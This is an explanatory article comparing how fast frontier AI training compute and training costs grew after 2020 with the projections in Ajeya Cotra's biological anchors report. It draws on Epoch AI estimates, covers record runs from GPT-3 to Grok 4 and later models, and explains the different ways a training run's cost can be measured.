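# How Fast Frontier Training Compute and Spending Grew After 2020, Compared With the Forecasts

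## What the forecasts multiplied together

To train a modern AI model, thousands of chips process a huge number of examples and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The amount of arithmetic in the largest training runs has risen steeply since about 2010, and so has their cost. Between 2020 and 2022, several forecasters projected both quantities forward to estimate when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world economy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report in four parts, is the best-known attempt. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon it should prepare for transformative AI (TAI). The anchors are estimates of how much computation human brains, and the evolution that produced them, have performed.

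Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation a developer could pay for. Nobody can look up the first amount. But spending and computation can be estimated from published model details and chip prices, so much of what Cotra projected for 2025 can now be compared with measurements.

### Operations, runs and growth factors

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A training run is the computation that produces one model, and its size is the total FLOP it takes, excluding earlier experiments and later use of the model. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10²⁴ FLOP.

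Cotra's reference point for 2020 was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. She estimated that its training run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Frontier models are those whose training compute is near the top of the range when they are released. The research group Epoch AI counts the ten largest in some analyses and the five largest in others. Because the numbers are so big, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

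Growth can be expressed as a growth factor, the number that multiplies a quantity in a year, or as a doubling time, how long the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 12/*d*. For a doubling time of six months, 12/6 is 2, so the yearly growth factor is 2², or 4. Differences in doubling time that look modest lead to very large differences in the quantity after five years.

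| Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1,024-fold |
| 12 months | 2 | 32-fold |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 5.7-fold |
| 30 months | 1.32 | 4-fold |

The same formula applies to falling prices. If the price of a FLOP halves every 30 months, a dollar buys 1.32 times as many FLOP each year as the year before. Growth factors multiply, so if a developer doubles its spending in a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, the training run uses 2.8 times as much compute.

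### What a developer can afford

Cotra defines transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she specified that economic growth would become ten times faster, so the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. As a proxy for the arrival date of transformative AI, she estimated when some developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would bring about this change. She told Filan that transformative AI might come earlier if a collection of specialised systems had the same effect first, or later if developers had the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

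The affordable amount in any year is a product:

affordable FLOP = dollars for one run × FLOP per dollar

AlphaStar shows the scale. At a million dollars for 10²³ FLOP, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷.

Cotra called the dollar term willingness to spend. It covers only the computation for a developer's most expensive single training run, and it assumes the developer believes it has a good chance of building an extraordinary system. She projected that this spending would rise very fast until 2025, then more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve and as developers use them better.

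Spending and the price of computation are worth keeping separate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* argues for this because chips had been getting cheaper per operation for decades, but spending on computation for machine learning had grown much faster than that in the preceding ten years. A FLOP count combines the two trends. The dollar figure is the better guide to what a run costs its developer in real terms, and so to how much further the developer might scale.

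A company that owns its chips can train a larger model on the same hardware by extending the run, which raises the cost of the run but not the size of the cluster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, includes run length as a separate factor in the multiplication and notes that Cotra had left it out, a reasonable simplification in 2020.

### What a transformative system would need

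Cotra put most of her effort into the other side of the comparison, which was how much training a transformative system would take with the methods of 2020. She couldn't measure this, so she considered six hypotheses and gave each a probability of being right.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
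| Short-horizon neural network | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | As above for networks, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | As above for networks, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
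| Evolution anchor | Computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Two of the anchors are close to plain arithmetic. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years. That is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, and machines need far more examples than people to learn a task, so she centred the lifetime hypothesis much higher, at about 10²⁸ FLOP according to *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the model. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our ancestors collectively performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, which comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over 1.2 billion years.

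The neural-network hypotheses, which carry 65% of the weight between them, use a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

Here *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to handle as much material as a person would in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain, reasoning that engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. *P* is the number of parameters, centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴. The constant *K* and the exponent α, about 0.8, convert the number of parameters into the number of training examples. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds pass before the model gets any feedback on whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses.

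The horizon *H* multiplies everything else, so making it a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. Cotra considered horizons from one subjective second to several years plausible and called this her biggest uncertainty. The medians for these hypotheses therefore range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

She then lowered the probabilities at the bottom of the distribution, because some company would surely have trained a transformative model already if 10²³ FLOP were enough. She set the probability below that level to roughly zero and phased out the discount by 10²⁷ FLOP. The remaining distribution still spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and that equal weights gave a similar median but quite different odds for the next five or ten years.

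All of this assumes the methods of 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. In Cotra's model, this lowers the whole distribution of compute requirements, halving them every two to three and a half years depending on the hypothesis. Other forecasters keep the requirement fixed and multiply the FLOP a developer can afford by the efficiency gain since some base year, which gives effective compute. Both methods give the same date for when a developer can afford the required compute.

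### From growth to a date

The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that falls below the compute a developer can afford that year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities from Cotra's best-guess inputs as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra put her overall median at 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough, a lower bar than she had pictured before.

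In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars as of 2021. At AlphaStar's 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 10³⁵ FLOP, well inside the neural-network range. No developer will ever spend that much, so the forecast depends on the price falling and the budget rising until the budget covers the price.

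How soon a developer can afford to train a given system depends on the combined annual growth factor for spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. In a hypothetical case, the system needs 10³⁴ FLOP and the developer can afford 10²⁶, a gap of eight orders of magnitude. If the combined factor is 4, the gap shrinks by 0.6 of an order of magnitude a year and closes in about 13 years. A factor of 2 would take nearly 27 years, and a factor of 10 would take eight.

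Cotra's own curves are more complicated, because each kind of growth slows and eventually hits a ceiling. The range of possible compute requirements also dampens the effect of any one change. When she tried a few changes on the spot with Filan, doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half years raised the probability for 2036 only from 20% to 25%. Starting with a budget of $100 billion instead of $1 billion had more effect on the near term, raising the five-year probability from 3% to 10%.

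Changing several inputs in the same direction moves the median date much further than changing one. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, collected forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Hadshar put their numbers into Cotra's model but kept her requirement distribution. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending and FLOP per dollar to grow more slowly. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox replaced its growth rates with ones from Epoch AI, the median moved to 2030. These are different models, so 2030 and 2090 are not the ends of one range, but in both cases new growth rates moved the median by more than a decade.

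The blogger Nostalgebraist called the report, in effect, a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, would continue. Astral Codex Ten rejects that criticism but accepts the broader one that the results of such an elaborate model can depend heavily on one or two inputs that its author could only roughly guess.

### Right about the level, wrong about the rate

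A forecast of this kind can be scored by level (whether the figure for 2025 was right) or by growth rate (whether the yearly factor was right). It can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 believes the largest training run costs $4 million and expects the cost to double every year. Consider two possible outcomes.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
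| Forecast | $4 million | $128 million | $4.1 billion | 2 |
| World A | $0.5 million | $122 million | $29.5 billion | 3 |
| World B | $40 million | $1.28 billion | $41 billion | 2 |

In World A, the forecast for 2025 is within about 5% of the true value, but only because the starting figure was eight times too high and the growth factor was too low, and the two errors cancelled. By 2030 the forecast is too low by a factor of seven. In World B, the 2025 forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but the error does not grow after that because the growth factor is exactly right.

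An error in the growth factor usually shifts a forecast date more than an error in the level does. With a combined growth factor of 2 a year, a tenfold error in level shifts the date by 3.3 years, however far off the date is. The shift from an error in the growth factor increases with the horizon, and Cotra's horizon was thirty years.

Both kinds of scoring have been used. Hadshar's comparison lists starting levels and doubling times separately and checks the levels against measurements. Astral Codex Ten compares yearly growth factors. Levels and growth are not fully separate, because forecasters often give levels for two dates and leave the reader to calculate the growth between them. Hadshar had to infer the superforecasters' doubling times from their answers for 2024 and for 2030 or 2050. If the earlier answer is too low and the later one is unchanged, the implied growth is too fast.

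### Where the measurements come from

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, which estimates the training computation of notable models, the cost of the runs and the price of chips. Its figures describe the past, but they are still estimates because developers seldom publish a full account of a run. Epoch also wrote a guide to Cotra's forecasting model, and she gave detailed feedback on it.

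The data mainly concern the inputs Cotra studied least. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the requirement distribution and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Cotra said the same, and ranked algorithmic progress last of the four. The requirement cannot be measured until somebody trains a transformative model.

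## How much computation the largest training runs have used

The largest training run completed by a given date is an observable counterpart to Cotra's affordable FLOP, since some developer could evidently pay for it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the manual for its database of models, describes two main ways to estimate how much computation a run used. One calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the model and its training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they reached. The database staff prefer the first method when they can use it, because the speed usually involves a guess.

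### From parameters and data

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. This forward pass produces a prediction. A backward pass then works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

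training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, and multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, so only their active parameters count.

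The rule is approximate. Epoch AI also calculated the training compute of the original transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 38% more. Most of the gap comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn words into numbers without any arithmetic. In a model the size of GPT-3, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the rule is more accurate.

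### From chips and time

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, its 2023 model, so the estimate has to start from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second in the 16-bit number format that was usual for training. At that speed, 25,000 chips would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days.

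Training runs fall well short of the chips' peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. According to Epoch AI, large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, which would put GPT-4's training compute between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 33% utilisation.

The recorded compute also depends on the number format, because the database counts an operation as one FLOP whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100, the A100's successor, can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can record up to twice as many FLOP in the same chip time, though each operation is less precise.

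### From test scores

When outsiders know neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

They tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, but for DeepSeek-V2 it overestimated compute by a factor of 4.6. The method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. The researchers did not use it for reasoning models, which work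 through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation raises their scores.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ by a factor of about three. The estimate based on benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) gives a rough pretraining cost for the model that is about two-fifths of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. If the price per FLOP was the same for both models, GPT-4.5 would have used around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

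### The sequence of records

The table lists the main record-setting runs since 2020. The figures for Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM come from applying the six-operations rule to the parameter and token counts their developers published. The other figures are Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens |
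| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 9 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Leaked chip count and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and test scores |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, duration and company statements |
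| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

The increase from one record to the next has varied widely. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, and Grok 3 about nine times as much as Gemini Ultra, but Grok 4 exceeded Grok 3 by less than a tenth. The evidence also gets weaker further down the table. Readers can check the first three rows against published papers, but the last four depend on leaks, inference and remarks by company executives.

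From GPT-3 to Grok 4 the record rose about 1,700-fold in a little over five years, an average growth factor of 4.3 a year.

### Growth rates and the choices behind them

The average growth rate between two record training runs ignores every other model. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to its whole database, which it had tripled in size since its 2022 analysis. The results depend on which models are included and whether the fitted trend allows the growth rate to change partway through.

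| Models in the fit | Period | Yearly growth factor | 90% interval | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 | 1,200-fold |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 | 4,200-fold |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | After 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 1,300-fold |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | After 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8–4.1 | 390-fold |
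| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 | 3,100-fold |

A model counts as notable here if it is highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best of its time on a recognised test. The growth rate stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied the number of models in the "frontier" from one to twenty.

Allowing the slope to change made much more difference. A single line through the ten largest models gives growth of 5.3 times a year, but a line that bends around 2018 fits better. The researchers suggest that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Past about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. The researchers say they are not confident in this explanation.

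How much growth slowed depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system that used far more compute than anything else of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3x a year. The researchers preferred to leave them out because DeepMind used most of that compute to simulate games for training data, which was unusual for machine learning. Leaving them out raises the later rate to 4.2x a year, or to 4.8x if the fit also allows a sudden jump at the break. Over five years, growth at 4.8x a year produces six to seven times as much compute as growth at 3.3x.

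Language models started small, but their training compute grew faster than the rest of the field's until they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around the time of GPT-3. Since then, the training compute of the ten largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. A single trend line fitted to all notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 9.5 times a year, but that period includes the catch-up, so a forecast based on this rate would have assumed that the faster growth would last.

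As a check, the researchers projected forward from GPT-3. If training compute grew 4× a year, the largest model would have used 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10²⁵ when Gemini Ultra did. At 5× a year, the figures would have been 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between these projections. Extending the projections to July 2025 gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, also falls between them, nearer the lower one.

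Growth was harder to predict in 2020 than it looks in hindsight. With data only up to June 2020, the same methods give growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest. Extrapolated to July 2025, those rates give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost fifty times apart.

The training compute of frontier language models is currently estimated to have grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years.

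The dashboard follows the five largest language models and shows a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020, much more than the 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The two figures are compatible because GPT-3 used far more compute than most other language models of early 2020, so a line fitted to the top five starts lower than a line drawn from GPT-3. Fivefold a year is the better estimate of growth for frontier language models as a group. The records up to Grok 4 suggest a little over fourfold a year for the single largest run, which is closer to what Cotra projected.

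### Undisclosed and unreleased models

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It had high-precision estimates for nine of them. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no estimate and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also used that much.

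Developers sometimes disclose partial information about a model's training compute. After business professor Ethan Mollick published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI used remarks like these to estimate that it took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI had less information about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's next large model. It reasoned that an earlier, smaller model had probably used 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Opus 4 was surely larger, and that Opus 4 might match other companies' biggest models. It therefore estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marked the estimate speculative.

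Epoch AI gives standard error bands for the estimates in its database. About 90% of the time, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Its manual lists GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. That band would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far too wide a range if the leaked chip count is even roughly right. Still, the estimates are uncertain enough that a difference like the one between 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP means little.

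Errors in single estimates affect a growth rate less than a ranking, because random errors partly cancel in a trend fitted to dozens of models whose compute spans several orders of magnitude. Errors that change over time distort the growth rate more. If developers increasingly hide their largest runs, for example, the measured trend will flatten even though actual growth continues.

The database cannot include models that nobody has announced. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) acknowledges this, as well as the delay between the end of a training run and the model's release. Epoch AI judges that the largest models of any period generally become public. That is plausible for the past, because companies had commercial reasons to sell their best models. But the largest models trained in the most recent months may not have been released yet, so the database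 could be missing them.

### Reinforcement learning

Until about 2024, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then refined the model in a much shorter stage called post-training. Epoch AI estimates that most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

Reasoning models increased the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. From about September 2024, developers found that it could improve a model a great deal. By one estimate, they could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months.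 In September 2025, Epoch AI doubted that this pace could last much more than another year.

Reinforcement learning makes the FLOP total harder to estimate. The chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which they do less efficiently than they process text in pretraining. In an analysis of developers' research computing, Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. A month of reinforcement learning may therefore yield only a half to a third as many FLOP as a month of pretraining on the same cluster. Anyone who knows only the chips and the dates has to guess how the developer divided the time between the two.

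It is also unclear which compute counts as part of a run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The two AlphaGo programs posed a similar problem because most of their compute went into generating data, and they were excluded from the 2024 regressions as atypical. Language models have since come to use a somewhat larger share of their compute this way.

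The largest training run no longer produces the best model as reliably as it once did. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would be the first such decrease in the series. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew much faster over that period because those runs include models such as Grok 3, which were very large but not clearly better than their rivals.

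### How large was Grok 4?

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, meaning hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of about $490 million. The estimate starts from what was known about Grok 3 and adds assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It depends largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch calls "often vague".

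An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so 246 million chip-hours at full speed would come to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the total is 3.5 × 10²⁶. The published figure of 5 × 10²⁶ would require 57% utilisation, which is above the usual range. The required utilisation would be lower if xAI trained partly in 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and would fall to 29% if it trained wholly in that format.

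Two independent calculations put Grok 3's training compute at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, below the 4.6 × 10²⁶ in the table of records. xAI pretrained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, which would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. The company also said Grok 3 had ten times the compute of Grok 2, which Epoch estimates at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

xAI's slides at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the model had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning. The journalist Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pretraining, at a quarter of the utilisation, it would add about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 3.9 × 10²⁶.

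The estimates of 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP differ partly because they count different things and partly because they make different assumptions about utilisation and number format. xAI could settle the disagreement but hasn't. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious because other estimates were closer to 10²⁶.

The choice of estimate for Grok 4 has little effect on the growth rate. Using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP lowers average growth since GPT-3 from 4.3 to 3.9 times a year, and at fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would make up the difference between the estimates in under four months. The date of the record is less certain. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining and added only reinforcement learning, the last large increase in the compute of the largest known run came in February 2025.

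### The record since July 2025

In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If training compute had grown by a factor of 5 a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is the most likely model to have passed it. OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also cited 100,000 chips and spoke of plans for four times as many, PC Gamer reported. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no FLOP figure for them.

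"Largest so far" for OpenAI means larger than GPT-4.5, which used less compute than Grok 4. The chip count is more informative. If the chips are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, around which OpenAI and its partners built the Texas site, each peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. A three-month run, which is common for frontier models, would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra therefore probably holds the record, but by a factor of perhaps one and a half, rather than the six or seven expected from the trend. A longer run or 8-bit training would bring it closer to the trend.

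xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and its next model may be a good deal larger. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing from May 2026 that describes Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2, the company's newer data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August that the site had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. All of it together, at 40% utilisation for three months, could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is almost exactly where the trend would be. SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and other users, so a run on that scale is unlikely for now. About a seventh of the site would be enough to match Grok 4 in the same time.

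Anthropic has published no chip count for Claude Mythos or Claude Fable, and Google has published none for Gemini 4, so outsiders' guesses about the computation used to train such models start from rumours of their size.

A record that stands for more than a year is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. The table shows gaps of sixteen months between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG and fourteen months between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3. Grok 3 raised the record ninefold, while fivefold annual growth would have raised it 6.5-fold over those fourteen months. Growth rates estimated over short periods are also imprecise. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

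The gap also doesn't show that growth has continued. The estimate of 5x a year since 2020 is based mostly on models released up to mid-2025, and most of the largest 2026 models lack the compute figures that would confirm or lower it. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in September 2026, average growth in the record since GPT-3 had fallen to 3.2x a year. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. A record of that size at the start of 2027 would put the average at 3.4x a year.

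## What the largest training run costs

Estimates of a training run's cost can differ widely even when the number of FLOP is agreed. Published estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, because "cost" can mean several different things. Whether Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 came true depends partly on which meaning is used.

### Four meanings of cost

A company that buys chips uses them for many projects over several years. Amortised cost charges a run only for the value the hardware loses while the run is under way, plus the electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated it for the largest models of the previous eight years. They assumed that chips lose value because newer chips do more per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip worth $100 today is then worth about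 $72 in a year's time. For a single run they used the formula

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the same rate of loss converted for use over short periods (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cluster used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. That is $32,000 for each of the 25,000 A100 chips in the leaked account of the run, including each chip's share of the servers and network. If the run began two years after the A100 went on sale, each chip was worth about $17,000 by then. A 95-day run takes 57 million chip-hours, or 6,500 chip-years, so the hardware lost about $35 million of its value. Adding electricity brings the total close to the researchers' own estimate of $40 million.

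The cost estimate depends a good deal on the depreciation rule. Cottier's January 2023 analysis for Epoch AI spread the price of a chip evenly over two years. Under that rule, GPT-4's share of the chips' price would be 95 days out of 730, or about $104 million.

Cloud rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price a cloud provider charges. That price includes electricity, networking and the provider's profit, so it overstates the cost for a developer that owns its chips or has negotiated a private rate. Across the models Cottier and colleagues studied, rental estimates were about twice the amortised ones. At that ratio, renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million.

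Someone has to raise the purchase price of the cluster before the run can start. That price is the best guide to who can afford to compete, but it overstates the cost of the run because the cluster can still be used afterward.

Development cost covers everything that led up to the model, including experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning, evaluation and the pay of the research staff. Cottier and colleagues assumed that development takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as the final run, and on this basis estimated that the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost of the four models they examined this way, so GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

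| Meaning of cost | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | about $80 million |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, with staff and energy | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million |

All of these leave out the data centre building, interest on borrowed money and payments for training data.

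Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend covers only the computation for the final run, so development cost and purchase price are the wrong figures to compare with it. Her figures are closest to rental costs because, as Hadshar notes, she based her price of computation on renting a V100, the Nvidia chip before the A100, for about $1 an hour. In 2022 she added that large companies pay two or three times less. Most of the measurements since then are amortised costs, which tend to be lower than rental costs for the same run.

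The difference shows up at her starting point, AlphaStar. Epoch AI's amortised estimate for it is $100,000, a tenth of her $1 million.

### Frontier runs from 2015 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch AI's database, which then held 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had compute estimates and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. The researchers kept those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. That left 45 models in the first version, according to the team's June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, and 41 in a later revision. They also collected 142 historical purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip, and fitted an exponential trend to each measure of cost.

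| Measure | Models | Yearly growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Purchase of the cluster | 40 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |

Amortised and rental costs differ by a factor of two but have grown at nearly the same rate. This is some evidence that the growth rate is right, since the two use different price data. The evidence is limited because both use the same estimates of chip-hours, and an error in those would affect both equally.

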